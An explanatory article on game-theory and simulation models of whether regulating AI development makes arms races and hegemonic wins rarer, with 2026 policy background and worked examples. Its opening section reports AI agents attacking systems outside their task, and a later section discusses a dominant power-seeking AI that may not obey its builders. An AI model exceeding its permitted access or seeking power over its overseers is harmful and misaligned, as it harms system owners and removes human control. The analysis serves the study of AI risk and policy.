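# Whether Regulating AI Development Makes Arms Races and Hegemonic Wins Less Frequent

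## The question and the kinds of model used to answer it

Companies and governments compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and many fear what will happen if a rival succeeds first. That fear can produce an arms race, in which competitors speed up because others are speeding up and accept risks they would otherwise avoid. The competition can also end in a hegemonic win, in which one competitor gains an irreversible lead and can use it to dominate the others.

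Governments can try to change the course of this competition with constraints such as penalties for unsafe development, limits on computing power, licences and treaties. Supporters argue that constraints slow a dangerous race, while opponents argue that they let a less scrupulous rival win. Both could be right, since a rule can make races rarer and still change who wins the ones that remain. Researchers have used game theory, computer simulations and experiments to try to work out when each side is right.

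### The dispute in late 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He gave two reasons. First, AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, so progress had sped up sharply since the summer. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's software agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

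The essay proposed a three-step plan. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Martin writes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that within a day the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed that a slowdown was needed.

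Martin writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not exploit it. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. In the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du describe the same problem between governments, with Washington afraid that slowing down would let China catch up and Beijing afraid that it would fall further behind.

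Some critics reject slowing AI development because they think it would help China, as in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026). Amodei shares more of this worry than that title suggests. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. It supports keeping American export controls while seeking safety cooperation with China. Both sides mostly agree that the lead over China matters, but they disagree about how rules would affect it.

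The White House chose self-regulation. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

- Companies monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep the models from breaking into outside systems.
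- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of it and receives the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly on safety standards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirement, but it leaves open the possibility that these measures will become law. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while the presidential adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

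In November Amodei asked for legislation on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a managed pace for the most advanced models. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. In September Amodei had complained that companies that support regulation are accused of "regulatory capture", or wanting rules that will favour them. Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Republicans in Congress have done little on AI rules, and that Democrats, who take control of both chambers in January, may try to do more despite a reluctant White House.

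The accord governs how companies check their models but lets them build as fast as they like, whereas Amodei's proposed law would limit speed. This difference matters for everything modellers have found. Among American laboratories, the speed limit would be a common constraint, one that binds all competitors alike. Between the United States and China, however, it would be a one-sided constraint, one that binds only some competitors, unless Beijing adopted something similar.

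### Why researchers turn to models

Nobody can learn what regulating AI development does in the usual way, by comparing places that have the rules with places that do not. If the leading laboratories slow down in 2027, the cause might be the accord, a fall in the stock market, another frightening incident, or technical difficulty, and there is no second 2027 without the accord to compare. No developer has yet gained a lead that its rivals cannot reverse, so there is also no record of hegemonic wins from which to calculate how often they happen under different rules.

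Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that AI systems scale and change quickly, so small changes in incentives or regulation may have large effects that depend on the order of events. If so, even a complete record might mislead, because it would show only one of many histories that could have happened.

A model lets researchers compare what happens under different rules when history doesn't provide the comparison. The modeller specifies who competes, what each competitor can do and what each gets from every outcome, then changes the rules and holds everything else fixed. This isolates the effect of the rules, but the result holds only where the assumptions do. Two careful modellers can reach opposite conclusions about the same law because one assumes that a small lead decides the contest and the other does not.

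### Three small games

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The players here are two states, A and B, and each either holds back or races. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a player, counting everything the player cares about, such as profit, security and the chance of a disaster. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice. This makes it stable, but it can still be bad for every player.

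The numbers in these tables are illustrative, and A's payoff comes first in each cell. A penalty for racing is subtracted from the payoff of whoever races.

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better for each player whatever the other does.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3. A promise to hold back does not help, because each player gains by breaking it. A penalty of more than 2 for racing makes holding back the better choice whatever the other player does, so neither races.

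The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Its other name, the trust dilemma, describes the problem better.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In this game, neither player would race if it expected the other to hold back. Joint restraint is therefore an equilibrium, but so is a joint race, because holding back alone is the worst outcome. A will hold back only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. A penalty of 1 for racing lowers that threshold to one third, and with a penalty of more than 2, a joint race is no longer an equilibrium.

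Chicken is the game of two drivers heading towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve.

| Chicken | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A joint race is now the worst outcome for both players, as it would be if it led to a catastrophe, so each prefers to hold back if the other is certain to race. If neither player chooses at random, there are two equilibria, and in each of them one player races while the other holds back. A penalty for racing of more than 1 on both players makes holding back the better choice for each, but a smaller penalty leaves both equilibria in place.

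The choice of game to model the AI contest is disputed. Martin describes a prisoner's dilemma between companies, and Zhang and Du describe one between states, but neither piece derives the label from measured payoffs. Martin's account of the laboratories, each willing to slow down given some assurance about the other, fits a stag hunt at least as well. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, assurance would not help, because a company would still do better by racing even if it were certain its rival would slow down. The difference matters for policy because in a stag hunt, Amodei's embedded evaluators might provide most of what is needed by letting each company see that the others are keeping their word. A prisoner's dilemma would also require someone to punish companies that break it.

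A penalty can also turn one game into another. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a penalty of 1.5 for racing is too small to stop racing entirely, but it turns the game into chicken. Racing against a rival that holds back now yields 3.5, still better than the 3 from both holding back. Racing against a rival that races yields −0.5, which is worse than the 0 from holding back. Both players racing is therefore no longer an equilibrium, but one racing while the other holds back now is.

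That result depends on the gaps between the payoffs. In this table, the gain from exploiting a rival's restraint (5 − 3 = 2) is larger than the loss from being the only one to hold back (1 − 0 = 1). If the loss were larger, a moderate penalty would produce a stag hunt instead, and joint restraint would become possible. A regulator who knows only that the game is a prisoner's dilemma therefore cannot predict what a moderate penalty will do.

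### From two players to many

The small games assume that players work out their best choice and make it once. Evolutionary game theory drops that assumption. It follows a population in which actors copy those who do better, so that successful strategies spread. One standard tool is the replicator equation. If *x* is the share of the population that holds back, then

d*x*/d*t* = *x* (*f* − *f̄*)

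where *f* is the average payoff of those who hold back and *f̄* is the average payoff of everyone. Restraint spreads when it pays better than average and shrinks when it pays worse.

If we apply this to the stag hunt, with actors meeting at random, restraint takes over the whole population when more than two thirds of them hold back at the start, and racing takes over when fewer do. A penalty of 1 lowers this tipping point to one third. These are the same numbers as in the two-player game, but they now refer to the share of actors who hold back at the start rather than to the level of trust required. Introducing the penalty when half the population holds back therefore reverses the outcome, but introducing it when only a quarter do does not change the outcome.

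Amodei's argument for a "race to the top" relies on companies imitating whatever succeeds. Amodei writes that when recruits turn down other companies and tell them they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Amodei also concedes that a company sets a stronger example from the front of the field, but that being at the front speeds up the whole field.

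Han and colleagues call many such models "highly stylized" and list features of real systems that current models struggle to capture: actors who differ widely from one another, laws that change as behaviour changes, and artificial agents that act together because one company owns them. Their examples concern mixed populations of people and machines, where a small fraction of agents that always cooperate can be enough to stabilise cooperation. This benefit depends on the intensity of selection, which is how strongly differences in payoff drive copying. It would be rash to apply that finding to a handful of laboratories. Copying also takes time and many rounds, and an AI race that ends in a hegemonic win may not have a second round.

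Agent-based models deal with some of these gaps. The modeller simulates many separate actors, gives each its own resources, capability and rules of behaviour, and lets them act step by step. One actor can start ahead, another can cheat on a treaty, and a third can change course after an accident. The overall outcome emerges from their interactions, so the modeller doesn't have to assume it in advance. But a model with thirty adjustable settings can produce almost any pattern, and it may be hard to find out which setting produced a given one. Han and colleagues also propose simulations in which language models play AI companies and regulators, which replaces hand-written rules with behaviour that is richer but harder to explain.

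### What a frequency means

Many of these simulations include chance events, such as whether an accident happens or a risky research project succeeds, so a single run shows very little. In a Monte Carlo study, the modeller runs the simulation thousands of times with new random draws and counts how often each outcome occurs.

Chicken is an example simple enough to check by hand. It has two equilibria in which only one player races, and a third in which each player races with the probability that makes the other indifferent between racing and not racing. With the payoffs above, that probability is one half, so in 10,000 runs both players would race in about 2,500 and exactly one would race in about 5,000. A penalty of 0.5 for racing lowers the probability to one quarter. Both players would then race in about 625 runs, and exactly one would race in about 3,750.

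The first count, 2,500 in 10,000, has a standard error of less than half a percentage point, so another 10,000 runs of the same program would give nearly the same count. The standard error does not measure whether the model's payoffs resemble those of Washington and Beijing.

The problem grows when the modeller also draws the assumptions at random. Decisiveness, for example, is how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning the whole contest. Suppose a hegemonic win occurs when, and only when, decisiveness exceeds 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. A modeller who draws values evenly from the whole scale will report wins in 20 per cent of runs, while one who draws evenly from the upper half will report 40 per cent. The results differ because the modellers chose different ranges, not because either knows more about AI.

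How often an outcome occurs across a model's runs depends on the assumptions the modeller chose, so the frequency is not a forecast. Comparisons are more reliable than the frequencies themselves. If a treaty makes wins rarer across every plausible range of assumptions, that result is useful even when no one believes the percentages. But a comparison can also reverse when the assumptions change. If a rule helps at low decisiveness and harms at high decisiveness, its average effect depends on how many runs of each kind the modeller happened to include.

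### Three questions with different answers

The chicken example shows why regulation's effects on arms races and hegemonic wins should be judged separately. The penalty of 0.5 cut joint races by three quarters, but cut runs with a lone racer by only one quarter. If a lone racer tends to become the hegemon, the penalty greatly reduced races but only modestly reduced hegemonic wins.

Whether constraints reduce races is a separate question from whether they reduce hegemonic wins. Han and colleagues also list safety investment and the concentration of power as separate things for models of AI regulation to explain. Much of the public argument treats the two questions as one, as if making the race less intense also settled who would hold power at the end of it.

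Critics of a slowdown are usually asking a different question, which is who wins when someone does. In the game of chicken, if only A faces a penalty of more than 1 for racing, A holds back whatever B does. B knows this and races. The two never race together, and B is always the lone racer.

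## What counts as an arms race and as a hegemonic win

If an arms race means that both players race, the game of chicken with a penalty on A alone produces no arms races. It could produce a hegemonic win in every run or in none, depending on what B must achieve for its lead to count as a win. Two modellers can therefore report different frequencies while agreeing on what happens in the contest.

### Arms races as mutual acceleration

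The best-known equations for an arms race come from Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who began working on the mathematics of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives them as

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

where *x* and *y* are the arms levels of two countries. Each equation gives the rate at which one country adds to its arms, and each has three terms:

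- The reaction terms, *ky* and *lx*, make a country arm faster when its rival has more arms.
- The fatigue terms, *ax* and *by*, slow a country down as its own arms become more of a burden.
- The grievance terms, *g* and *h*, are what a country would add even if neither side had any arms. They are negative if it is content.

Suppose the first country adds one unit of arms. The second responds until its own fatigue balances the new threat, which takes *l*/*b* units, and the first answers with *kl*/*ab* units. If *kl* is smaller than *ab*, each round of responses is smaller than the last and arms levels settle. If *kl* is larger, the responses grow and the race can run away. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, adds that this can happen even when both grievance terms are negative, so two countries with no aggressive aims can still end up in a runaway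 race if they start with enough arms.

A constraint that makes arming more costly can enter these equations as extra fatigue. Suppose *k* and *l* are 2 and the other four numbers are 1. Then *kl* is 4 and *ab* is 1, so the race runs away. A common constraint that raises both *a* and *b* to 3 stops the runaway, and each country settles at 1 unit of arms. A one-sided constraint that raises only *a*, to 6, also stops it, but the constrained country settles at 1.5 units and its rival at 4. Anyone who counted only runaway races would rate the two constraints as equally successful.

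Richardson tested the equations on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which together grew from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913. The yearly rises were £5.6 million, £10.1 million, £23.8 million and £50.3 million. Each was roughly double the one before, which fits a runaway race. But Germany cut its budget slightly in 1910, so the first year would count as part of the race under a rule based on combined spending but not under one that requires every country to spend more.

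Richardson also distinguished the speed of a race from its acceleration, and thought acceleration was the better sign of danger. In *What Richardson Got Right (and Wrong) About Arms Races and War*, Diehl (2020) notes that later researchers have mostly looked at speed. The pre-war race began between 1911 and 1912 if a race means total spending growth of more than 10 per cent a year, but it was already under way when the figures start if a race means increasing growth.

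Choices about how to define and count arms races have changed the conclusions of research. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace counted 28 arms races and found that 23 had ended in war. In a 1983 recount, Diehl found 13 arms races, three of which had ended in war. The two used different measures of an arms race, and Wallace had split the world wars into many separate pairs of countries. Historians use the term more sparingly than either. Diehl reports that Richardson found them mentioning an arms race before only 10 of the 84 wars between 1820 and 1929.

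Even a good measure of acceleration doesn't show why it happened. Smith points out that two countries' arms can grow exponentially because of pressures inside each country, or because both are responding to a third. Similarly, two AI companies that double their computing power every year might be reacting to each other, or to cheaper chips and customer demand. The spending figures are also unreliable. Barnum, Fariss and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring Arms* that gaps and measurement errors in military spending data threaten existing findings. Data on AI companies may be worse, since states have published defence budgets for far longer than these companies have existed.

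Smith notes that Richardson's condition for stability can hold for each pair among three countries while the three together are unstable. Suppose each country has a fatigue of 1 and reacts to each rival with a strength of 0.6. Any two of them alone would settle, because the product of their reactions, 0.36, is less than the product of their fatigues, 1. With all three, each country's combined reaction to its rivals is 1.2, which exceeds its fatigue of 1, and the race escalates without limit. A study of the United States and China alone could therefore miss a race that a third competitor would set off.

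*A critique of the Richardson equations* (Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues, 2017) measures how often this kind of instability occurs in simulations of an extended three-party version. Each batch had 100 runs with random settings, and hostility settled down in only 13 runs of a typical batch. A run counted as settled only if the total change in a step fell below 0.0001 within 100 steps, so the other 87 could include runs that were calming down slowly as well as runaway races. Some runs oscillated, and the paper describes one as a possible "near miss". The percentage also depends on the range of the random settings, which included negative reactions to represent allies and peacekeepers.

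### Arms races as choices, and as excess

Games such as chicken avoid these measurement problems because they define an arms race as the outcome in which both players choose to race. Counting these outcomes is easy, but it doesn't show whether each player races because the other does. In a stag hunt, each player races only because it expects the other to, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each races whatever the other does.

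A choice between two options also hides how hard the players race. To capture that, a modeller can measure how far speed, spending or risk exceeds the cooperative level, meaning the level that would be best for the competitors if they could make a binding agreement. Suppose two companies choose speeds *s*₁ and *s*₂, and the first company's payoff is

*s*₁ + (*s*₁ − *s*₂) − *s*₁²/2

with the second's payoff the mirror image. The first term is the value of progress, the second is the value of being ahead, and the last is the cost, including the risk of accidents. Each company does best for itself at a speed of 2, whatever the other does. If they had to move at the same speed, neither would be ahead and both would do best at 1. The race therefore doubles their speed and lowers each company's payoff from 0.5 to 0.

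A penalty of 0.5 per unit of speed slows both companies to 1.5, which halves the excess. If any speed above 1 counts as an arms race, one still happens every time. If only speeds above 1.75 count, the penalty eliminates arms races. A constraint can therefore have a large effect on either the frequency or the intensity of races and none on the other.

Excess is hard to measure because nobody observes the cooperative level. A modeller can calculate it from assumed payoffs, but a regulator would have to estimate how fast companies would go without the rivalry. A company without rivals might also take too much risk because other people would bear most of the harm, but that would not be an arms race.

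### Three tests for a hegemonic win

The simplest test for a hegemonic win is a threshold. A modeller might require a certain share of the world's computing power, or a certain ratio between the leader and the next competitor. In one simulation with many players, a "dominant win" means that the winner scores at least twice as much as the runner-up. Policymakers have used such thresholds too. Smith mentions that before the First World War, Britain aimed to have a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined.

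A threshold is easy to apply, but it measures size at one moment. In the Richardson example with a one-sided constraint, the unconstrained country ends with 4 units of arms and its rival with 1.5, which passes the twice-the-runner-up test. Whether it could dominate its rival depends on decisiveness. If a state with 1.5 units can still deter an attack, the gap may matter very little.

Another test is how long the lead lasts, which is also the subject of an economic model from the research organisation RAND. The lead must survive the rival's attempts to catch up, including theft, imitation and heavier spending. No simulation runs forever, so a modeller has to choose how long a lead must last to count as permanent.

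The strictest test of a hegemonic win is control over rivals. *Chaos or ReOrder?*, a study of the world system, uses the sociologist Giovanni Arrighi's definition of hegemony as a state's power to exercise "functions of leadership and governance over a system of sovereign states". By this definition, a state far richer than all others would not be a hegemon if they could ignore it.

A hegemonic win requires both durability and control, and any threshold is only a proxy for them. Being first to build a powerful system doesn't qualify if rivals match it three months later, and neither does a longer lead that rivals can still close. A market monopoly that lasts for decades doesn't qualify if its owner remains subject to a government that can tax it or break it up. A state, however, could dominate its rivals with no market share by keeping its best system for military use.

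### What decides between one power and several

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have drafted a paper on what they call the polarity problem, which is whether the arrival of very powerful, power-seeking AI systems would leave one of them dominant or several coexisting. They define an attack as an action that permanently disempowers a rival that has not yet mounted a defence, so their definition of winning includes durability and control.

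In their simplest model the outcome depends on three lengths of time. The leader needs a certain time to prepare an attack, and the laggard needs a certain time to prepare a defence but starts later. One system ends up dominant if

attack time < lag time + defence time

so the laggard has to make up for its late start as well as prepare its defence. Since nobody knows these times, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat them as uncertain and calculate probabilities. With an average lag of 60, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, a single dominant power is almost certain. With a lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and the same defence time, its probability is about 0.3 per cent.

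Regulation can change the lag by limiting the speed of development. Suppose that in the second case a common constraint halves everyone's pace, which doubles both the average lag and the uncertainty about it but leaves the attack and defence times unchanged. The probability of a single dominant power then rises from 0.3 per cent to about two thirds. The opposite result is also possible. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect limits on the resources of all projects to favour an outcome with several powers, which would follow if scarce resources added more time to attacks than to the lag and the defence combined.

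In the model, more competitors make a single winner less likely, because the attacker has to defeat every one of them before it can defend itself. Uncertainty about who is ahead has the same effect, because a system that might be behind has more reason to defend itself than to attack.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein disagree with the philosopher Nick Bostrom about how to measure a lead. Bostrom imagines a project that is six months ahead of the next one. The project takes nine months to go from human-level AI to a crossover point, after which progress speeds up, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover, and Bostrom concludes that this gives it a decisive strategic advantage. In the simple timing model, only the attack, defence and lag times count, so the acceleration makes no difference.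 But the model assumes that a completed defence always works, however capable the attacker has become. If superior capability can break through a defence, the acceleration does matter.

The winner in this model is an AI system, which may not obey the company or state that built it. If it does not, a run in which it becomes the one dominant power still counts as a hegemonic win, even though it is a catastrophe for every human competitor. A modeller who wants to know which country wins has to decide how to classify such runs.

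### Recounting a simulated AI race

*A Game-Theoretic Model of Global AI Development Race* (2024), a preprint, simulates competition between the United States, China, India, Germany and Russia. Each country's development and investment levels together determine its monthly return. Development grows faster when a country has a larger market share or invests more. A country "dominates" when its return reaches a cap of one billion.

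Over ten runs the United States dominated in 10, China in 9 and Germany in 7, while India and Russia never did. These figures sound like the results of a contest with one winner, but they add up to 26 dominations in ten runs. Two countries reached the cap in four runs and three did in the other six. Different rules for counting give very different results from the same runs:

| What counts as a win | Result over ten runs |
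|---|---|
| A country reaches the cap, counted per country | 26 wins |
| At least one country reaches the cap | 10 runs |
| Exactly one country reaches the cap | 0 runs |
| The top return is at least twice the runner-up's | 0 runs |

The preprint reports minus 16 runs without domination, which it attributes to a small bug. The code subtracts the number of dominations (26) from the number of runs (ten), which would be correct only if no run had more than one domination.

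The exact threshold also matters. Germany finished one run with a return of 992 million and therefore did not dominate. If the threshold were 800 million, Germany would have dominated in all ten runs, more often than China.

The time limit matters even more. The code runs for 120 months, although the preprint discusses its results as covering the next five years, and a comment in the code shows that the limit was once 60. No country could reach the cap in 60 months at the published growth rates. The ordinary rule allows growth of at most 20 per cent a month, which would multiply the American starting level by about 56,000 over that period, but reaching the cap at full investment takes a multiple of about 270,000. After 120 months, the countries still below the cap are growing by roughly 10 per cent a month, so all five would reach it in about two more years. The model would therefore produce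 no dominant countries after five years, two or three after ten, and five after twelve.

Domination in the preprint is just the date on which a country reaches a fixed size. That country then drops out of the calculation and has no effect on its rivals. The preprint also reports "a slight edge" for the United States over China, but the two countries start with identical values and follow identical rules, so their results of 10 and 9 differ only by chance. The preprint has no variable for regulation, which it leaves to future research, so it offers no evidence about whether regulation makes arms races or hegemonic wins rarer.

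### Hegemons without a natural cut-off

*Modelling Hegemonic Power Transition in Cyberspace* (Brizhinev, Ryan and Bradbury, 2018) presents an agent-based model in which states can take wealth from one another. States meet in pairs and either cooperate, which makes both richer, or fight. Bradbury explains in the published code, *Cyberworld 1 1.2.0*, that the modeller can vary how wealth affects the chance of victory, which amounts to varying decisiveness.

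Brizhinev and colleagues found that the hegemons that emerged in this model were the far end of a continuous distribution of power and lifetimes, not a separate kind of state. The results therefore have no natural cutoff between hegemons and merely strong states. If doubling the power required to count as a hegemon halves the number of states that qualify, for example, a modeller can halve the reported frequency of hegemony just by changing that threshold. It is better to report the whole distribution, or at least the results for several thresholds.

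The Strategist's *Modelling the Trump effect* describes two runs of the model with 20 initially equal states. In the run with low cooperation, one hegemon lasts a long time and usually defeats its challengers. Hegemons are richer in the run with higher cooperation, but rivals periodically replace them, as happens at about steps 1,500 and 1,750.

More cooperation therefore produces more hegemons with shorter reigns. This makes hegemonic wins more frequent if every new hegemon counts as a win, but less frequent if only leads that last for most of the run count. The second method comes closer to measuring hegemonic wins.

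### How to read a reported frequency

Five questions help in judging any claim about how often arms races or hegemonic wins occur:

- What threshold did the modeller use, and does the result survive a slightly different one? A constraint that appears to prevent hegemonic wins may only have moved the leader from just above the line to just below it.
- How long did each run last? A constraint that delays a win by five years will seem to prevent it if the simulation stops after four.
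- How many runs were there? A competitor that wins all ten could, by ordinary statistical standards, have a true win rate as low as 74 per cent. More runs would narrow that range.
- What happened to ties? Two equal leaders may count as two wins, one win or none, and only a win by a single competitor can be hegemonic.
- Where did the catastrophes go? Suppose 40 of 100 runs end in a disaster that nobody wins, and half of the remaining 60 end in a hegemonic win. If a constraint cuts the disasters to 10 and half of the remaining 90 still end in a win, wins rise from 30 to 45. The constraint seems to favour hegemony, although all it has done is let more runs reach an ending that somebody could win.

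## A two-state race worked through under different rules

This worked example tracks arms races and hegemonic wins separately as the rules change. It uses invented numbers to keep the arithmetic easy, so it is an illustration, not a forecast.

### The payoffs

Two equally capable states, A and B, choose at the same moment whether to race or restrain. *V* is the value of winning.

- If both restrain, each gets 3.
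- If one races alone, it pays a cost of 2, wins hegemony and ends with *V* − 2. The other gets 0.
- If both race, each pays 2 for an even chance of the prize, so each expects *V*/2 − 2.

The states know *V*, but the modeller knows only that it is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 10. Each unit of that range therefore accounts for 10 per cent of cases.

A constraint subtracts an expected penalty, *e*, from the payoff of any state that races. The expected penalty is the chance of detection times the fine, so a fine of 10 with a one-in-five chance of detection gives an *e* of 2.

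| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, *V* − 2 − *e* |
| **A races** | *V* − 2 − *e*, 0 | *V*/2 − 2 − *e*, *V*/2 − 2 − *e* |

### When each outcome is stable

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and *V* − 2 − *e* by racing, so A restrains as long as *V* is at most 5 + *e*. The same holds for B, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium within that limit.

If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and *V*/2 − 2 − *e* by racing, so A joins the race if *V* is at least 4 + 2*e*. Above that threshold, a joint race is an equilibrium.

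Increasing the penalty raises the race threshold twice as fast as the restraint limit. A state racing alone collects the whole prize, so one more unit of prize offsets one more unit of penalty. In a joint race, each state expects only half the prize, so offsetting that unit of penalty takes two more units of prize.

With a penalty below 1, the race threshold (4 + 2*e*) is lower than the restraint limit (5 + *e*). Both equilibria exist for prizes between the two, and the example assumes for now that the states choose restraint. With a penalty above 1, the restraint limit is lower than the race threshold. For prizes between them, each state would race if the other restrained but would rather yield and get 0 than race against a state that is already racing, so one races and the other yields.

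The result is an uncontested hegemonic win, in which one state becomes dominant because its rival decides that competing isn't worth it. No arms race takes place, since only one state speeds up. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest parallel among published models, "Subversion", in which the leader pauses for fear of catastrophe while the laggard races.

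The size of the prize also determines which of the small games the states are playing. With no penalty and *V* below 4, restraint is the better choice whatever the other state does. The game is a stag hunt when *V* is between 4 and 5, and a prisoner's dilemma above 5. With a penalty of 2, restraint is the better choice whatever the other state does until *V* reaches 7. The game is then chicken between 7 and 8, and a prisoner's dilemma above 8. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point by varying the probability that AI kills everyone.

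### What the penalty does

The table gives the percentage of cases that end in each way, assuming that every joint race produces one hegemon.

| Expected penalty | Both restrain | Both race | One races alone | Hegemonic wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 on both | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 on both | 70 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 3 on both | 80 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 on both | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
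| 2 on A only | 50 | 20 | 30 | 50 |

A penalty of 1 turns a tenth of all cases from races into mutual restraint, so races and hegemonic wins fall together. Higher penalties eliminate races before they eliminate wins. Raising the penalty from 1 to 2 removes races from another 20 per cent of cases, but only half of those become restraint. In the other half, one state still races and the other no longer finds it worthwhile to respond. At a penalty of 3 there are no races left, yet one case in five still ends with a hegemon. Wins disappear only at a penalty of 5, which is large enough to make racing alone unattractive even for the biggest prize.

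A penalty of 3 prevents races only if the prize never exceeds 10. If *V* could be anything up to 15, the same penalty would leave joint races in a third of cases and uncontested wins in another 13 per cent. A regulator who underestimates the prize will set the penalty too low.

### Binding only one state

The last row of the table applies the penalty of 2 to A alone. B still finds it worthwhile to race alone whenever *V* is above 5, but A now joins a race only when *V* is at least 8. For prizes between 5 and 8, B races and A yields.

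When the penalty binds only A, joint races fall from 50 to 20 per cent, as they do when it binds both states. Hegemonic wins stay at 50 per cent, but B's share of that total rises from 25 percentage points to 40, while A's falls from 25 to 10. A larger penalty on A would not reduce the total, because B's temptation to race depends only on the prize and B's own costs. With a penalty of 3, A never joins a race and B takes all 50 points.

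A would hesitate to go first because adopting the rule alone lowers its average payoff. Without any rule, each state averages about 2.4 across all prizes. A penalty of 2 on A alone lowers A's average to 1.6 and raises B's to about 3.4. A common penalty of 2 brings both back to about 2.4, and a common penalty of 3 gives each 2.8. In this example, A has good reason to refuse to adopt the rule alone but to accept a strong version together with B. A weak common rule is less attractive than no rule. With a penalty of 1 on both, each state averages 2.2, because the states still race in 40 per cent of cases and are now penalised for it.

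### If most races produce no hegemon

So far every joint race has had a single winner. Suppose instead that only 40 per cent do, and that in the rest the two states finish close together and split the prize. Each state still expects half the prize from a joint race, so neither changes its choices. Races are as frequent as before, but fewer end in a hegemonic win.

| Expected penalty | Wins if every race has one winner | Wins if 40 per cent of races do |
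|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 20 |
| 1 on both | 40 | 16 |
| 2 on both | 30 | 18 |
| 3 on both | 20 | 20 |
| 5 on both | 0 | 0 |
| 2 on A only | 50 | 38 |

Without a penalty, the 50 races now produce 20 hegemons. A penalty of 1 leaves 40 races and 16 hegemons. At a penalty of 2, the 20 remaining races produce 8 hegemons, but the 10 uncontested wins bring the total to 18. At a penalty of 3, there are no races, but there are 20 uncontested wins, so hegemony is as common as it was without a penalty.

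The direction changes because uncontested wins replace some of the races. Between penalties of 1 and 3, for every 20 fewer races, there are 10 more cases of restraint and 10 more uncontested wins. This reduces hegemonic wins only if more than half of the races would have produced a hegemon. If fewer than half would have, each increase in the penalty within this range makes hegemony more frequent.

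The rule that binds only A does worse. It replaces 30 contested races, which would have produced 12 hegemons, with 30 uncontested wins for B. Total hegemonic wins rise from 20 to 38, and B takes 34 of them. This one-sided rule makes hegemonic wins more frequent whenever a race has any chance of ending without a hegemon. Critics who say that one-sided restraint hands victory to a rival are right about this case, but their argument doesn't apply to a penalty of 5 on both states.

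### If fear decides

The example also assumes that the states choose restraint whenever restraint and racing are both equilibria. If fear makes them choose racing instead, then without a penalty they race whenever *V* is above 4, and races rise from 50 to 60 per cent of cases, though neither state wants the additional races.

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, show how fear can have this effect even between governments that would both prefer peace. Each government suspects that the other might be one of the few that would arm regardless, and that small chance is enough to make a slightly nervous government arm. A calmer government must then allow for the nervous ones as well as the aggressive ones, so it arms too, and the same reasoning leads still calmer governments to arm. If governments are uncertain enough about each other's payoffs, an arms race can become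 the only equilibrium, however rare the aggressive type is.

Milder fear has a smaller effect. If each state thinks the other is as likely to race as to restrain, it races only when *V* is above about 4.7, and races occur in 53 per cent of cases.

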